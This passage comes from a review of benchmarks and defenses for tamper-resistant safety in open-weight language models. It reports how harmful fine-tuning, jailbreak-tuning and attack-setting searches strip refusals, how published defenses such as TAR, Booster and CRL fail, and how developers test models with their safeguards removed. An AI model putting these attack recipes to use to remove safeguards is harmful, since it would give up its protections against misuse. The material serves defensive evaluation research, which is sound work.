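The refusal count relies on string matching, though, so it can count a harmful answer as a refusal. The SafeTuneBed paper prints one answer that contains "I cannot" but that the judge rated 3 out of 5 for harmfulness.

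Gong and colleagues tested their own repair, which moves a fine-tuned model's internal representations of 50 harmful prompts back to where they were before fine-tuning. After LoRA training on ten harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 90% of the test questions, and the repair reduced this to zero. With 100 examples, the repair reduced the rate only from 86% to 26%. It also did little for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which still gave harmful answers to more than 80% of the questions. The original Mistral model already gave harmful answers to 64%, so there was less safety to restore.

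As a comparison, Gong and colleagues tried to repair models by training them on 1,000 answers labeled as safe. This raised the harmful score of a Llama model already trained on harmless mathematics from 10% to about 61%. Entesari and Fazlyab had a similar result with answers labeled as safe in BeaverTails, a dataset from the same project as the one Gong and colleagues used. Both results suggest that such data can weaken the safety of a well-trained chat model, which is a problem for any test that uses it for safety training.

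The detoxification methods, which try to remove harmful knowledge before release, gave Llama almost no protection. After training on ten harmful examples, the undefended model had a harmful score of about 91%, and the three defended models scored between 85% and 95%.

### How TamperBench searches for the strongest attack

TamperBench has the most demanding protocol of the four. Hossain and colleagues first tested 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with a defense built in.

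Two of the nine attacks fine-tune on harmless text to model accidental damage. Six others fine-tune on harmful data. Of these, one trains all the weights, one uses LoRA, one uses French translations, and three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds wording like that of a jailbreak prompt to the harmful examples. The last attack leaves the weights unchanged and optimizes the numerical representation of the prompt.

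For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, the procedure is:

1. A search program runs the attack 40 times. It varies settings such as the learning rate, the number of steps (up to 1,024) and the prompt format, and uses earlier results to choose the next settings.
2. After each run, the attacked model answers harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. A judge gives the answers a score from 0 to 1, which is high if the model complies and its answers are specific and convincing.
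3. The model also answers 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning.
4. The researchers discard every run that cost the model more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, and report the most harmful of the rest.

If $H(c)$ and $U(c)$ are the StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro scores after the run with settings $c$, and $U_0$ is the MMLU-Pro score before the attack, the reported result is

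$$\max_{c} H(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(c) \ge 0.9\,U_0$$

Without the limit, the search can choose an attack that leaves the model too weak to be useful. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the highest StrongREJECT score, training all the weights of Qwen3-8B reduced its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. But a badly damaged model can also get a low harmfulness score. In Gong and colleagues' tests on Llama, a very high learning rate destroyed the model's abilities and brought its harmful score close to zero.

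The 10% limit is a matter of judgment. With a limit of 20%, harmfulness rose further, particularly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The search tries to maximize harmfulness alone, and the researchers apply the limit only afterwards, so some of the 40 runs may go to settings they later discard. A search that applied the limit from the start might find stronger attacks, so the published worst cases are probably too low.

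### No defense withstood the full attacks

All 21 models had worst-case StrongREJECT scores above 0.74. For undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, those scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but ordinary fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

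TAR was the best of the five released defenses, lowering the worst case by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this gap came from formatting, since 22% of the TAR model's answers didn't give a letter. When a language model graded the answers by their content, TAR still scored only 0.24. This fits the Princeton team's earlier re-test, which found severe damage to TAR's general ability.

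CRL trains a model to represent harmful prompts similarly so that it cannot answer them in detail. The model kept its general ability. CRL lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the worst case was 0.87, almost the same as with no defense.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly with the settings from the original papers. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average over the malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

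Targeted Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites training data into text that is more predictable to the model, seriously damaged the models' capabilities. On the Llama models, MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, while average harmfulness after the malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or more. CTRL's rewriting may not be the cause, since ordinary training on the same data without it caused similar damage.

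Poor implementation could also explain a failure, so the team checked its versions in milder tests. Booster passed, lowering the score of an attacked Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03. RSN-Tune, which adjusts only the neurons that respond to harmful prompts, showed no benefit even when the team ran the original code, so its failure in TamperBench is weak evidence of how much stronger the new attacks are. RSN-Tune's developers meant it for harmless fine-tuning, and CRL's developers focused on attacks through prompts and internal representations. Neither group claimed that its defense would stop a determined attacker who retrains the model.

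### The same defense under a weak and a strong attack

Several of these defenses assume a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. At 16 examples per step, that is at most about 20 harmful examples. The full attack allows up to 1,024 steps on harmful data.

They also tuned two defenses, which is rarely done for baselines. They first searched for the best weak attack on the undefended model, then ran 30 trials to find the defense settings that worked best against it. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the defended model. This last search matters because a defense tuned against one attack might work only against that attack's exact settings.

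| Defense with searched settings | Model | StrongREJECT, weak attack | StrongREJECT, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | Cut from 0.56 to 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster | Llama-3-8B | Cut from 0.56 to 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| TAR-V | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Cut from 0.39 to 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

On Qwen3-8B, a model defended with Booster is among the safest in this literature under the weak attack but nearly as harmful as an undefended model under the strong attack. The defense is the same in both tests, so two papers that assumed different attackers could correctly report opposite conclusions about whether Booster works.

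The weak attack is closer to what a fine-tuning service faces, since the provider can screen the data and limit the number of steps. The test is harder on defenses than a real service would be in one respect, because the attacker can still choose the learning rate. But a customer with a larger dataset could get more than 20 harmful examples past the screening, and Booster's modest result on Llama-3-8B shows that even this weak attack can succeed on another model.

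In five of six cases, the tuned defense also reduced the model's general ability less than the default version did. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the drop in MMLU-Pro score shrank from 0.14 to 0.08. This supports the suspicion that copied settings make some baselines look worse than they are, although no tuned defense withstood the strong attack.

TAR-V is the version of TAR in the Targeted Vaccine code. It simulates a single attack step with a simple optimizer, while the original TAR simulates 64 steps with a more powerful one. Papers that take their TAR baseline from this code would therefore test a considerably weaker defense under the same name.

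### How much depends on the safety score

Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other safety benchmarks on 48 combinations of model and attack. For each benchmark, they ranked the combinations by how much the score changed. They then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with StrongREJECT |
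|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.71 |
| SafetyGap | 0.66 |
| Policy-Eval | 0.54 |

If the changes follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.71 means two benchmarks agree about 76% of the time on which of two attacked models became more harmful. At 0.54 they agree about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This much agreement is enough to recognize an attack that removes most refusals, but not to rank defenses whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

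The scores depend on the judge, even when the questions stay the same. The main results use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and CRL and the undefended model both averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks. When the team instead used a small model trained to imitate such scores, CRL averaged 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76. TAR averaged only 0.41 with this second judge, a much larger advantage over the undefended model than its worst-case result suggests.

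StrongREJECT can also make a less capable model look safer. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but the smaller model refused only slightly more often (12% against 10%). It scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

TamperBench is also limited because most of its models are small, although brief tests of two larger ones gave no sign that size helps. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 with LoRA, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version. The experiments cover only safeguards that make a model refuse, not those that remove hazardous knowledge. They also leave out every defense that acts during or after fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether a provider should use Lisa or Safe LoRA.

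### Measuring the whole course of an attack

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed object that this treats a model that stays safe for 400 steps like one that fails after 50, if both end up in the same state. They therefore test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and calculate a "tamper resistance integral":

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

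Here $t$ is the training step and $T$ is the length of the attack. Safety is the model's error rate on hazardous biology questions, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The published scores are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack, with the integral divided by $T$.

Suppose the product of safety and capability is 0.4 while a safeguard holds and 0.2 after it fails. Over a 500-step attack, a model that fails at step 400 averages 0.36 and one that fails at step 50 averages 0.22, although both finish at 0.2. The integral therefore gives a higher score to a safeguard that lasts longer. Weak resistance, in Rosati and colleagues' immunization conditions, also gives credit for delay. But an average over the attack provides little information about the worst case. The attacks also use a single learning rate, with no search for a stronger setting.

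TamperTest lowers a model's score when an attack ruins its general ability, which counts against the defense, whereas TamperBench treats such an attack as a failure. Under TamperTest, a defense like CTRAP that left an attacked model guessing on every four-option question would have a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, and its score would be their product, 0.19. An undefended model with a safety of 0.35 and a capability of 0.60 would score 0.21 and look more resistant, even though only the undefended model would be useful to the attacker.

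Among the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, the released TAR model came last, with a score of 0.145. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Guessing on four-option questions would give a safety of about 0.75, so the TAR model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Some of its apparent safety probably comes from the same formatting problem that appeared in TamperBench.

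The undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.316. LAT, which trains a model to withstand disturbances of its internal activations, scored 0.321. RR, which disrupts the activations that lead to harmful answers, scored 0.297. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe LAT as better than the undefended model, but changing the batch size alone moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than the gap between it and either defended model. The two defended models also start from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1.

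Phi-3-Mini, an undefended model, scored highest at 0.358. Most of the eleven models never had hazardous knowledge removed, so a high score may only mean that a model knew little hazardous biology to begin with. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's carefully selected training data may explain its score. If so, the result would support filtering data, not any of the three defenses.

### Where the benchmarks agree

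Across the benchmarks, fine-tuning on enough harmful data defeats the alignment-stage defenses they cover. TamperBench and TamperTest also give similar results for LAT and RR. In TamperBench, the LAT and RR models refused about as rarely as the undefended model after malicious attacks, and in TamperTest neither differed clearly from the undefended model.

TAR has the lowest worst-case score of the released defenses in TamperBench but ranks last in TamperTest. In both, the TAR model resists tampering somewhat better but has lost much of its general ability. The results differ because the two benchmarks weight resistance and general ability differently.

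Findings on Vaccine's side effects are harder to reconcile. SafeTuneBed found almost no loss of general knowledge with Vaccine, while TamperBench found that Targeted Vaccine destroyed most of the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy. The two benchmarks tested different versions of the defense and of Llama, and SafeTuneBed measured knowledge after the user's fine-tuning, while TamperBench measured it before. Hossain and colleagues note that Targeted Vaccine's developers measured usefulness only after fine-tuning and may not have designed the model to work well before then.

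### Defense papers in late 2026

Two defense papers from the autumn of 2026 show little sign of sharing a common test. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Vaccine and Booster in one training procedure for fine-tuning services. It keeps much of the older BeaverTails protocol, including Llama-2-7B as the starting model, but judges answers with OpenAI's moderation service. It uses none of the four benchmarks.

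Akram and colleagues' threat model is a customer who hides a small share of harmful examples in benign data, but all 500 examples in their attack are harmful. They test each model on ten prompts, with one run and no undefended reference model. The combined defense kept 20% of its refusals in one run and 40% in another with identical settings. They report all of this and call their result an observed pattern, not an established effect.

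Another problem is that they set the strength of Booster's penalty to 0.001 and try values up to 0.1, whereas the TamperBench search covers values from 1 to 20. A penalty this weak may have had hardly any influence, which could explain why changing its strength had no consistent effect on refusals. If so, their "Booster-only" baseline is a poor guide to what Booster can do.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, address the loss of safety when a user fine-tunes a model, even on harmless data. Their defense rewrites the weights in new coordinates that concentrate safety-related information and freezes the most important 10%. In the experiment that motivates the method, they fine-tune a safety-trained Llama-2-7B and test it with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The harmfulness measure averaged 53.84 after ordinary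 fine-tuning, 33.95 with 10% of the original weights frozen, and 14.67 with their method. This setup matches neither the BeaverTails protocol nor any of the four benchmarks.

Two papers are too few to establish a trend, and the TamperBench conference paper appeared only in August 2026. TamperBench also does not accommodate defenses that act during fine-tuning, such as Kim and colleagues'. SafeTuneBed does accommodate them, and it had been available since 2025. The computing required may be another obstacle. Akram and colleagues ran all their experiments in about three hours on one GPU, while a full TamperBench test requires 320 fine-tuning runs for every defended model.

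## What model developers and fine-tuning services can use

No shared ranking yet covers enough defenses and models for practitioners to choose a defense from it. Operators of fine-tuning services and publishers of open-weight models have to judge a defense from its own paper and then try it themselves, and the two groups need different information from that paper.

### Five questions for a defense paper

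| Question | What a service operator needs | What an open-weight publisher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker match mine? | A customer who controls only the data, tested at several harmful-data ratios, including $p = 0$ | Someone who picks the data, learning rate, method and length of training |
| Did the undefended model face the same attack? | Yes, after the same amount of safety training | Yes, with a separate search for the strongest attack on each model |
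| Did the researchers tune the baselines? | Yes, and they included simple options such as filtering the data | Yes, on the model they were defending |
| Did they measure ability? | On the customer's task, and on harmless questions the model might now refuse | Before release and again after the attack, with written answers |
| Did they release code or weights? | Code, to apply the defense to the service's own model | The defended weights too, so that outsiders can attack them |

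For both model developers and fine-tuning services, the most serious fault is a missing or mismatched undefended model, because the defense's score then means little. Untuned baselines are a less serious fault, because a reader can still see whether a new defense is better than no defense, even if it remains unclear whether it is better than Booster.

A difference between the attacker a paper assumes and the one a developer faces matters mainly to developers who publish their model's weights. A defense that withstands a fine-tuning service's customers can still fail against someone who has the weights, as Booster did in TamperBench.

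Released weights let other researchers attack the exact model in the paper, as the Princeton team did with TAR. The code is more useful to an operator, who should check that it implements the full published method, which TAR-V does not.

### The questions applied to *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose that publishers who train their own models defend them by removing text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data, so that the models never learn it. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

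The filter uses a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents accompanying WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. It flags any training document that contains at least two of these terms. The strong version discards all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. A weaker version sends flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier and keeps those it labels harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

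**The attacker** has the weights and fine-tunes the model on the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defenses. A publisher faces this kind of attacker, but could face a stronger one. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack four times, twice with LoRA and twice on all the weights, all at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and reported the average. TAR's resistance changed a lot with the learning rate, so a publisher would want a search over learning rates and the result of the most successful run.

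The attack was also cheap. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost $340 even at $10 per GPU-hour. The attacker's text amounts to less than 0.1% of the model's training data, so a well-funded attacker could supply far more.

Using the same documents for the filter and the attack helps the attacker, because the training text closely matches the test questions. But it also helps the defense, because the filter was aimed at exactly this material. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about hazardous subjects that the list of terms misses.

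**The undefended model** is a better control than most defense papers have. It has the same architecture as the defended model, was trained on the same number of tokens and was tested against the same attacks, so the two differ only in their training data.

The baselines are two versions of circuit breaking (called RR in TamperBench and TamperTest), one of which adds LAT. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and had done badly in earlier re-tests. They chose the layers for circuit breaking based on earlier work. Better settings might have improved circuit breaking's results, though probably not enough to close a tenfold gap.

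**Ability** did not noticeably decline on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. These tests use multiple-choice or one-word answers, so they could miss the kind of incoherence that TAR caused. That is less of a concern with filtering, because it changes the training data and not the training procedure.

O'Brien and colleagues also measured hazardous knowledge more carefully than most. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, far above chance, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. Other papers use the ordinary version of the benchmark, where a score in the forties may reflect test-taking tricks as much as knowledge of biology.

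**Code, data and models** are all public.

The main limit of the defense, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model can use information from its prompt that it never learned. When they put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They point out that someone who can find such passages could also read them without a model, so the model may add little.

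A publisher that trains its own models therefore has good reason to consider filtering out hazardous knowledge, but should test the defense against a stronger attack before relying on it. A publisher that builds on someone else's model can't use this defense, because the data must be filtered before the model is trained. The paper also leaves a service operator's main problem unsolved, because the models it tested had no chat training and so had no refusals for a customer to remove. Filtering out virology also wouldn't prevent a model from writing phishing emails.

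However, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a service could use filtering in another way, by training its model without the hazardous material and keeping that material in a separate database that only trusted customers may search.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, before release. OpenAI assumed that an attacker would remove the safeguards and measured how dangerous the resulting model could be, instead of trying to show that the safeguards would last.

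Their attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with the reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero and left general ability intact. Further training aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in computer security, where it practiced on hacking challenges.

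One biology test shows why this was necessary. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, but after the training it scored higher than human experts. Testing only the released version would have missed its ability to answer the questions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 that does not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same in outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. In computer security, gpt-oss also did worse than o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological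 capabilities of open models, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, in the same way as gpt-oss. This is a fault by the standard of the five questions, but it biases the comparison against OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss adds little risk. The rivals would probably have scored higher after the same training, which would have made the extra risk from gpt-oss look even smaller.

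A more important weakness is that the standard is relative. If a release is acceptable whenever it adds little to what is already available, the permitted level of danger rises with each new open model. A publisher that copies OpenAI's method should therefore also set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with its "High" threshold.

The study can help a publisher decide what to ask first, which is whether the worst version of a model is dangerous enough to matter. If it isn't, the publisher doesn't need a tamper-resistant safeguard. If it is, none of the post-training defenses tested so far would be a good reason to release the model. The study doesn't help anyone choose a defense, since it tests none.

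### Removing data from larger models

OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have both removed hazardous material from much larger models than those in *Deep Ignorance*, with smaller effects.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without that halving. After both models had been trained to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology. Halving the data on a subject evidently leaves enough for a large model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues instead discarded every document that their filter flagged.

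Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

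The company then compared versions trained with and without this material. Each had three attempts at every task in an in-house test, which required working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5 |
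| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and put the model below a rival open model it had previously outperformed. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. The released version still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so the removal did not make the model safe in any absolute sense.

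Fine-tuning might bring the lost ability back, but Maier's account of the announcement describes no test of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the removal came after the original pretraining and could not undo what K3 had already learned. Hacking is also closer to ordinary programming than hazardous virology is to ordinary biology, which makes it harder to remove hacking ability and keep programming ability. But an attacker who can already solve 81% of the tasks has little need to recover the rest.

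### Do other developers test after fine-tuning?

Shortly before OpenAI's study, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, found little sign in developers' disclosures that they had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Meta reported assessing Llama for chemical and biological risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 included a brief safety evaluation, apparently without any attempt to remove the safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

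The toolkit is meant to make such tests easy. It removes a model's safeguards, either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by a method that edits the weights without training, and computes

$$\text{safety gap} = A_1 C_1 - A_0 C_0$$

Here $A$ is the model's accuracy on WMDP questions, $C$ is the share of dangerous requests it complies with, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the removal. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of the requests before fine-tuning, and 68% and 95% after. The product of $A$ and $C$ rises from 0.035 to 0.646, so the gap is about 0.61, which means refusals had hidden nearly all of the danger.

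This is a rough measure, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guesses every answer but complies with every request has a product of 0.25, even though its answers are useless. Still, the gap clearly grows with model size across versions of Llama 3 and Qwen-2.5 with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. Most defense papers test models with eight billion parameters or fewer, where a failed safeguard releases less capability.

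Disclosures from 2026 are mixed. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. The report leaves out malicious fine-tuning because Meta assumes that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models. Meta plans to include malicious fine-tuning in future reports.

The assumption is weak because a malicious user may not need to fine-tune a model. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The omission also makes it harder to interpret Meta's own comparison, which found the model no more dangerous than three existing open models. One of the three, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes gave general advice on a hacking challenge without attempting it, which Meta says may have lowered its score.

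Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes models and runs a fine-tuning service, tested its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling with the safeguards removed before releasing it in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities. The company also gave outside testers early access, including FAR.AI for weapons and computer security. Like OpenAI, it judged risk relative to existing open models, and it concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond them. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" but gives no scores for them, so other publishers cannot compare their own models with the result.

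Dombrowski and colleagues' observation therefore no longer holds for every developer. OpenAI has published a detailed test, Thinking Machines Lab has published the conclusion of one, and Meta has postponed its own. None of these companies reports testing a defense from the academic literature and measuring how long it lasts.

### What a service can do that a publisher cannot

Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards into four kinds. A developer can limit what the model can do, train it to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, or control who has access. Only the first two still work once the weights are public. A fine-tuning service can use all four, so its defense only has to fail rarely enough for its filters and staff to handle the failures.

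An operator can find out with fairly little effort whether a defense meets that standard, because it already has the model, the default training settings and a good idea of what customers upload. A sensible trial would take a few typical customer tasks and fine-tune on each with the candidate defense, with data filtering alone, with both and with neither. It would run each of these setups with several seeds on clean data, on data with a few percent of harmful examples mixed in, and on data chosen by someone who knows the defense and the filter. The operator would then test the resulting models on harmful requests, harmless requests and the customer's task. The results would apply only to that operator's service.

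A company that plans to publish a model's weights can also offer the model through a fine-tuning service first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced in November that the model would initially be available with closed weights on Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The company intended to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing. During that week, the likely attacker is a customer, whose activity the company can monitor and whose access it can withdraw. The company still has to base its decision to publish on tests against an attacker who has the weights.
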